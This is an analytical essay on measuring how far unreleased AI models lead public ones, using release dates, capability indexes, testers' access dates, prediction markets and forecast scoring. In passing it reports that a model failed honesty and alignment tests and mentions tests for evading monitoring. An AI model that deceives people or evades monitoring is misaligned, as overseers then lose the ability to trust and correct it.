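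The measured gap between models also depends on which date is used for each. For o3, Epoch AI's table gives a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and a release date of 16 April 2025. Mixing the two kinds of date can make a gap involving o3 almost four months too long or too short.

### Why more companies make the industry look faster

Suppose five companies each release a model every 60 days. In 300 days they release 25 models between them, so the average gap across the industry is

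60/5 = 12 days.

If five more companies join at the same pace, the gap falls to six days, even though no company has sped up. This pooling effect could in principle explain ARK's whole trend. If two companies each release a model every 75 days, the pooled average gap is 37.5 days, and with seven such companies it is 10.7 days. Some developers probably sped up between 2023 and 2026, but the pooled figure can't show how many or by how much.

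Using the median makes the pooled gap look even shorter, because releases bunch together. If the five companies' schedules are unrelated, the median is typically about 9.5 days, while the average is 12. Bunching is common in practice. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February 2026.

Calculating each company's gaps separately avoids the pooling effect. The result is also more useful to customers who are committed to one supplier and must wait for its next model. The pooled figure suits customers who can switch freely to the newest model.

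### Measuring the wait when some features are still missing

Announcement lag is harder to measure because some announced features haven't come out yet. Suppose a company announced six features and released three of them after 2, 4 and 9 months. The other three are still unreleased 3, 6 and 12 months after their announcements.

The three released features had an average lag of five months, but that underestimates the typical lag because it leaves out the features that are taking longest. Three of the six features were released within nine months, but that 50% rate is probably too low because two of the other three were announced less than nine months ago.

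Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each case for as long as it was observed. At each release, the analyst calculates what share of the features still under observation remained unreleased, then multiplies these shares together.

| Month | Features under observation | Released that month | Share of them left waiting | Estimated share of all features still waiting |
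|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 31% |

Only four features count at month 4, because one has already come out and the company announced another just three months ago. The final figure is

5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 31%,

so about 69% of features arrive by month 9. The median wait is nine months, much longer than the five-month average of the known lags. With only six features the estimate is very rough, and the usual formula puts its typical error at about 25 percentage points. For the seven well-known announcements of 2024 and 2025, the same calculation gives a median wait of 316 days, though delays had helped to make several of them well known.

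The method assumes that recently announced features have the same prospects as older ones. If the company has started announcing features earlier in their development, the new ones will take longer to release and the estimate will be too optimistic.

Cancelled features need separate treatment because they will never be released. Treating them as missing data assumes that they would have come out at the same rate as the rest. Suppose the company cancelled one of the six features at month 6, when three were still under observation. An estimated 62.5% of features were still waiting then, and a third of that share, or 21% of all features, now counts as cancelled. If half of the remaining 42% come out at month 9, the estimate is 58% released, 21% cancelled and 21% still waiting. Treating the cancelled feature as missing would give an estimate of 69% released.

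A company may also drop a feature without telling anyone. If a company has stopped mentioning some features, the analyst can do the calculation twice, counting those features as missing the first time and as cancelled the second, and report both results.

### One scale for many models

Dates alone cannot show how much better a new model is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

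1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one 40 points above it should score 98%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. This lets analysts compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models were tested on the benchmarks used for both. Epoch AI currently uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

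The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. When Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 rather than 130 does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The index becomes less precise when models get almost perfect scores on the available tests. With a slope of 0.1, improving from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds only 0.4 points of capability, but improving from 98% to 99% adds about 7, so one lucky answer can look like months of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that the skills needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

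Even a public model's score is therefore uncertain. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.7, with a plausible range of 155.1 to 165.4, a spread equal to almost nine months of progress at the recent rate. The gap between two models' scores can be more certain than either score, because some errors affect both. For instance, if the hardest tests are harder than the index assumes, the top models' scores are all too low. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to allow direct comparisons between models and better-justified ranges, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

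### Turning a gap in points into months

The more direct way to convert a score gap into time is to find when the leading models first reached the weaker model's score. Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, scored 151.6 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, available since 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least 153 days behind.

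The other way is to divide the gap by the rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, a leading closed model at the time, and

6.1/14 × 365 ≈ 160 days.

The two methods agree well in this case, but they can differ. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Dividing 8 points by 14 points per year gives a lag of almost seven months instead of four.

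The most likely reason is that closed models improved unusually fast in 2026. When a closed model jumps ahead, the gap in points grows immediately, but the date when closed models first reached the open model's score stays the same, so matching dates works better for a model that is behind. Division is more useful for an unreleased model that is ahead of every public model, since there is no date to match yet.

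Separate tests of computer security by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest a similar lag. As Commey reports, the institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

Dividing a model's gain by a rate of progress to convert it into months also requires the right rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Mythos Preview, put the model's gain at about 8 points, which had previously taken about six months. The title's figure of over eight months seems to come from multiplying two months by Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up.

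Pooling companies' scores can also distort the rate. The best score across all companies began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that only OpenAI had sped up at that point. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so it would be wrong to conclude that the industry's pace doubled twice. A forecaster estimating how far ahead Anthropic's private models are should use Anthropic's own recent rate.

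### What it takes to measure a private lead

To apply this method to a private model, analysts need its scores on tests also run on public models under similar conditions, and the date when staff could first use it. Outsiders rarely have this information. Epoch AI's table lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, as unreleased but gives no score for it.

Anthropic published much of the missing data on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about the company's progress by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 listed the scores from the article's charts, including those of three unreleased models, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

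| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 |

If the months show when these models became usable, Opus 5.5 overtook the August model 22 to 52 days after that model appeared. No public model in the charts had matched the September model by 5 December, at least 66 days after it appeared.

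The November model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. The public Fable models gained 9.5 points in the 153 days from 9 June to 9 November, or about 23 points a year. At that rate, a 6.9-point lead equals three and a half to four months of progress.

Dividing the gap by the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic reported in the spring would give six months, but that rate comes from an older version of the index. In September's version, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5, while in December's, the corresponding Fable models are 4.7 points apart. An analyst should therefore take the gap and the rate from the same version.

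According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the institute, these scores also cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's because few test results connect the two indexes. Comparisons between companies are also uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, but Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configuration and its own in their best internal one.

A comparison of a single pair of models may fall just before or just after a launch, when the gap is unusually large or small. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton therefore calculated Anthropic's gap for every day from late February to late September 2026. The average was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable 5 was unavailable. That is roughly two and a half to four and a half months, depending on the rate used to convert points to months. Brinton used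 the dates when most Anthropic employees could first use each model, which suit an estimate of the lead better than the dates when training ended.

Brinton's data came from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore see the size of the gap but only some of the evidence about what is causing it.

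Evaluators working inside the companies could run the same tests on private and public models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give several outside organisations access similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Anthropic has also proposed publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures could help explain a lead but don't measure it.

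### Why release counts and capability growth can disagree

ARK's figures show releases becoming less frequent in 2025, with the median gap between them rising from 13.5 to 17 days. But the best ECI score kept rising at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, so a forecaster who looked only at release dates would have wrongly inferred a slowdown.

Sometimes the two measures move together. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. Each scored a little under 5 points higher than the model before it, so Anthropic was releasing models more often without making smaller improvements. But errors of a few points in the scores could change that conclusion.

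More frequent releases can also make capability seem to grow faster. Suppose a company's best private model improves steadily by 14 points a year. If the company releases its best model every six months, the public model is on average three months behind the private one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to half a month. During the switch, the public sees about 3 extra points of progress, although research has not sped up.

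Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models and reading off a value for each day. It also tried three other ways of preparing the data and reached the same broad conclusions. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, and the mathematics index. Progress had stayed steady on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

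The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and companies can train models directly on the results. A three-month lead on such an index may therefore be shorter or longer for work that is harder to check, such as giving legal advice or running a project.

### Measuring a model before it is finished

Kaplan wrote the article in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for pacing AI development. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers can measure loss early, and Kaplan considers it excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

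Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a forecast based on loss alone would have wrongly ranked it above o1.

Anthropic's internal August model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which customers got in November. The August loss was therefore a good early sign of how strong Fable 5.2's pretrained model would be. But the similar losses did not reflect the gap on the index, where Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. Later training probably explains much of that difference.

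The relationship between loss and capability can also change. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable speed-up in the ECI. If regulators or rival companies used loss as a limit, a developer could make its figure look worse, for example by changing the final stage of pretraining. The commercial cost would be small, because customers don't pay for low loss and would not notice the change.

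Training compute is an even weaker guide. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Kaplan recommends tracking loss, capability after training, results of tests for evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

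### What outside testers' access dates show

When a company discloses nothing about internal use, the date on which outsiders began testing a model sets a minimum for its holding time, because a working version must have existed by then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists these dates from company and evaluator reports. Its author compiled the list with an AI model and then spot-checked it.

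| Model | Outside testers had a version by | General release | Minimum holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
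| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had a working version, though perhaps not the final one, at least 28 days before the public did.

The true holding time can be far longer than the minimum. For o1-preview the minimum is nine days, but reports of the project appeared ten months before its release. Short windows also reflect how companies treat evaluators more than how fast they release models. The window was seven days for Sonnet 4.5 and ten weeks for GPT-4o, perhaps only because Anthropic gave less notice. Many companies publish no dates, so the seven models in the table are not a fair sample of the industry.

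Sources can disagree even about the length of a test. OpenAI's system card said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR said three weeks. A test's start date is more useful than its duration for measuring how long a company holds a model before release, because the holding time continues after testing ends.

Longer testing would make these dates more informative. The EU's code of practice says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If a company allowed that much time before every release, outsiders would know that it had held each model for at least four weeks.

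### Recording each milestone separately

Many of these measurement problems arise because databases give each model only one release date. Commey proposes recording four dates: when the company announces the model, when customers can use it on the company's servers, when anyone can download the weights, and when a particular group can run it.

The gaps between these dates vary widely. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing it, while Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 could be downloaded the day they were announced. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, let customers use it on its servers immediately and published the weights 11 days later. But Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital that downloaded the weights probably still couldn't run it. Commey chose these models to illustrate different kinds of release,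 so they cannot show which gaps are typical.

Commey's four dates are enough to calculate announcement lag, but not holding time or capability lead. For those, a record also needs the date when staff first used the model and its score on a common index, preferably with the index version. The record should include withdrawals too, since a database that gives only Fable 5's release date would miss its 19-day suspension.

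## Whether signs of unreleased features improve forecasts

In the last few weeks before a launch, someone who follows announcements and leaks can probably predict the release date better than a trend line can. Extending trends works fairly well for predicting how capable public models will be a year ahead, and early signs help mainly when a test is new or a model jumps ahead of the trend. No published study seems to compare the two methods directly, so the evidence comes from forecasts made and scored for other reasons.

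A forecaster has to predict separately whether a feature will ship, when it will ship, and how capable it will be. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI therefore missed its planned launch month even though it had a working model. It had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by November, so a forecaster who expected GPT-6.1 in October would have been wrong about the version and the month but right that a newer Astra model would ship that autumn.

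The date of the first Astra release revealed little about the size of the improvement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap". But Willison (2026) noted that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's programming index, Astra scored 2 points higher than Sol. Its big gains were in areas such as research mathematics, which a broad index can easily miss.

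### Updating on one sign

Suppose 30% of features of a certain kind ship within six months. People who inspect the software find working code for 80% of the features that ship and 20% of those that don't. Out of 100 features, 30 ship and 24 of these have code, while 70 don't ship and 14 of these have code. Once inspectors find code, the chance that a feature will ship is

24/(24 + 14) ≈ 63%.

If they look and find nothing, the chance falls to 6 in 62, or about 10%. This figure applies only if no build-time flag had removed the code.

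Finding a feature's code is a useful sign because code turns up four times as often for features that ship as for those that don't. If inspectors found code for 60% of the features that don't ship, finding it would raise the chance of release only from 30% to 36%. Nobody knows well how often code turns up for features that don't ship, because companies seldom announce that they have dropped a feature.

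A second sign from the same leak usually adds little. Suppose the leaked files also contain menu text for the feature. Engineers write menu text for most features they have already built. If 95% of coded features that ship have menu text, and 90% of those that don't ship also have it, finding it raises the chance that the feature ships only from 63% to 64%. The chance would rise to 87% if menu text were as informative as code and independent of it. More articles about the same leak add nothing. A sign from a different part of the process, such as an outside tester receiving the model, raises the chance much more.

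### Scoring the forecasts

A Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the feature ships | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (baseline) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 63% (after finding code) | 0.14 | 0.40 |

When a feature with working code fails to ship, a forecaster who gave it a 63% chance scores worse than one who always says 30%, so a single result is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Over the 38 features with code, 24 of which ship, the 63% forecast has an average Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the 30% forecast (lower is better). Over all 100 features, a forecaster who says 63% for features with code and 10% for the rest averages 0.14, compared with 0.21 for one who always says 30%.

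### Forecasts of release dates

Forecasting platforms have recorded many predictions about OpenAI's launches. Metaculus combines its users' estimates into a community forecast on questions such as *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). On Manifold, people bet play money on questions like *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* and *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*.

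| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 announcement (Metaculus, 1,229 forecasters) | 14 August 2025, with a 50% chance of 30 July to 12 September | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 public access (Metaculus, 113 forecasters) | 12 August 2025, with a 50% chance of 3 August to 3 September | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-6 release (Metaculus, 15 forecasters, autumn 2025) | 6 May 2027, with a 50% chance of 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 3 September 2026 |
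| GPT-5 before August 2025 (Manifold) | 24% | No (Brier score 0.06) |
| GPT-5 before September 2025 (Manifold) | 75% | Yes (0.06) |
| GPT-6 before June 2026 (Manifold) | 9% | No (0.01) |

The two GPT-5 dates on Metaculus are the last forecasts before the questions closed, when a launch was clearly near, so they are less impressive than they look. Metaculus also scores the community's forecasts over the whole time a question is open. A score of zero means they did no better than treating every date as equally likely, and the community scored only 7.0 on the announcement and 11.6 on public access.

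The GPT-6 forecast, made about a year ahead, gave a date eight months too late. A crude trend line would have done worse: adding the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to GPT-5's release date gives 1 January 2028. But a single gap is too little to establish a trend, and OpenAI also released several models numbered between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Metaculus also asked *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). The community's last forecast was 99.9%, but the question closed a day after the launch, so forecasters may only have been responding to the news.

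### When a disclosure or leak moved the odds

Astra offers a better test, because traders priced its release before and after an official disclosure. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it planned to make the model available "soon". According to Stokastic's *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, a contract paying a dollar if Astra came out before 18 September rose from 73 cents on Monday night to 93 cents on Wednesday morning. OpenAI began the release on Thursday. If those prices are read as probabilities, the Brier score improved from 0.07 to less than 0.01. The odds rose from about 2.7 to 1 to about 13 to 1, so traders treated the news as nearly five times as likely if a release was close as if it was not.

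A separate October contract on a model called "GPT-6" stayed at 42 to 49 cents through Tuesday afternoon because OpenAI had not said that Astra would have that name. Much of the uncertainty in a release market can therefore be about a model's name, which doesn't indicate what customers will be able to do with it.

A leak seems to have had a similar effect in April. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported that the implied chance of a release by 23 April had risen from 64% to 93% in a week on the betting site Polymarket, following a leak from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). This is weaker evidence than the Astra case because the 93% figure dates from release day itself, and other news and rumours that week could explain part of the rise.

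The odds moved in the right direction both times, but both models shipped. A forecaster also needs to know how often the odds jump and no release follows. GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good case to examine, since traders who trusted OpenAI's October plan would have lost money.

Market prices may also reflect confidential information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. Thirteen accounts opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of ChatGPT's browser bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew found that four accounts made more than $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. OpenAI has fired an employee for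 using confidential information in such markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

Insider bets make prices more useful to someone who only wants to know the release date. They also make it harder to tell whether public clues have any value, because when a price rises just after a leak, the cause may be an employee's bet rather than the leak.

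### Forecasts of test scores

The best public record of capability forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents predicted the best scores that any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

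| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
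| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how much the scores changed in a year. Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The largest error in the benchmark forecasts, on Cybench, came partly from ignoring trends. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons for their forecasts and found that many had relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores. The starting score in the survey was also out of date. The survey's organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, 10 percentage points above the score they gave.

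Extrapolating past trends did underestimate revenue. Many respondents assumed it would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, even measured from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion.

Respondents also did poorly at predicting how dangerous OpenAI would judge its models to be. Their median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its risk level were 60% for computer security, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which makes the average Brier score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. However, OpenAI rewrote its risk categories during the year, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the 30% question unscored. Without that question, the average is a respectable 0.14.

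### What the o3 preview did to the forecasts

OpenAI announced its unreleased o3 model halfway through the survey, which created a rough natural experiment. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. These are probably percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median forecast for the end of 2025. If so, since the actual result was 40.7%, the median would have risen from roughly 11% to 51%.

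The update was therefore in the right direction and cut the error by about two-thirds, though it was somewhat too large. Part of the overshoot may have come from taking OpenAI's own figure at face value. The final result used Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was closer to 18.7%. A specialist who wrote Epoch AI's review also overreacted, predicting in May 2025 that the year's best score would clearly pass 50% and later blaming this partly on reading too much into o3.

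On SWE-bench Verified, the same announcement may have made forecasts less accurate. The median forecast was 7 points too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for the preview, and some respondents reasoned that a score already that high would soon approach the maximum. Binksmith and colleagues did not count 71.7% as a record because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem.

Different people also answered before and after the announcement, so the comparison isn't as clean as asking the same group twice. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, answered on 13 December 2024, a week before o3, and still came third of the 421. A good forecaster could thus beat almost everyone who had seen the year's biggest early sign without having seen it herself. Cotra concluded in her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and the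 revenue forecast was much too low.

### AI 2027 and other graded forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made dated predictions about what companies would build privately as well as what they would sell. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

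By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. The higher figure may reflect faster progress, but the graders had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been well behind the forecast. The figure also depends on how they combine results. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%.

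Cotra's forecasts for 2026 erred the other way. In January, Cotra listed five tasks that AI had an 80% chance of doing by December and five that it had a 20% chance of doing, which implied that it would do about five of the ten. By 13 August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Whether it had done one of the harder tasks, producing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, was arguable because AI could find the results but struggled to explain them. Planning a child's birthday party remained doubtful. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, especially in mathematics.

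The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has a longer record. It made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, and by its own count 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Because the forecasts didn't include probabilities, the 48% hit rate could reflect either poor judgement or bold predictions. AI Digest's survey for 2026, introduced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, does collect numerical forecasts, but nobody can score its year-end questions until the year is over.

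### Trend lines against early signs

The case for forecasting from trends is that they draw on many models and tests, including disappointing ones, so no single company can easily distort them. Early signs have usually been filtered, because companies choose which private scores to publish and journalists report the most exciting lines of leaked code. Forecasters can also use trends over any time horizon, whereas the clearest early signs tend to appear only days or weeks before a launch.

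Early signs of unreleased features improve forecasts most when the benchmark trend is short or doesn't exist. FrontierMath was about a month old when OpenAI announced o3, so forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. In May 2026, app inspectors found traces of background assistants that no benchmark trend could have suggested. A published score can also reveal a jump, as Mythos Preview's did.

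A forecaster can use both by starting from the trend and moving part of the way towards the sign. Say a trend predicts a score of 50% with a typical error of 10 points, and a private model's result suggests 70% with a typical error of 15 because the public version may be weaker. If the errors are independent, each estimate deserves weight in proportion to one over its squared error:

(50/10² + 70/15²) / (1/10² + 1/15²) ≈ 56%.

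The AI Futures Project made a similar correction for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that AI's speed-up of programming had grown from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed was doubling about every two months. But the second survey came just after Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model. The project kept the model as evidence but treated it as if it had arrived when the long-term trend would have produced it, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

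### A fair comparison

A direct test would compare two groups of equally skilled forecasters. Both would get past release dates and benchmark scores, but only one would also get announcements, leaks and results from unreleased models. The organisers would choose the features to forecast before anyone knew the outcomes. They would include some features with no early sign, because a list drawn only from leaks could not be used to measure how often features arrive without a leak.

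Each group would give the chance that a feature ships within six months, a range of release dates, and a predicted score on a named test at general release. The organisers would have to define in advance what counts as the same feature, or a change of name like Astra's could decide the result. They should also collect forecasts six months, three months and one week before each deadline, because signs that help only in the final week are of little use to a business choosing software for next year.

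Such a study is feasible. If working code were as informative as in the 30% example, a study of about 85 features would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores at the usual significance level. It would actually need more features, because those from one company often depend on the same model and are released or delayed together.
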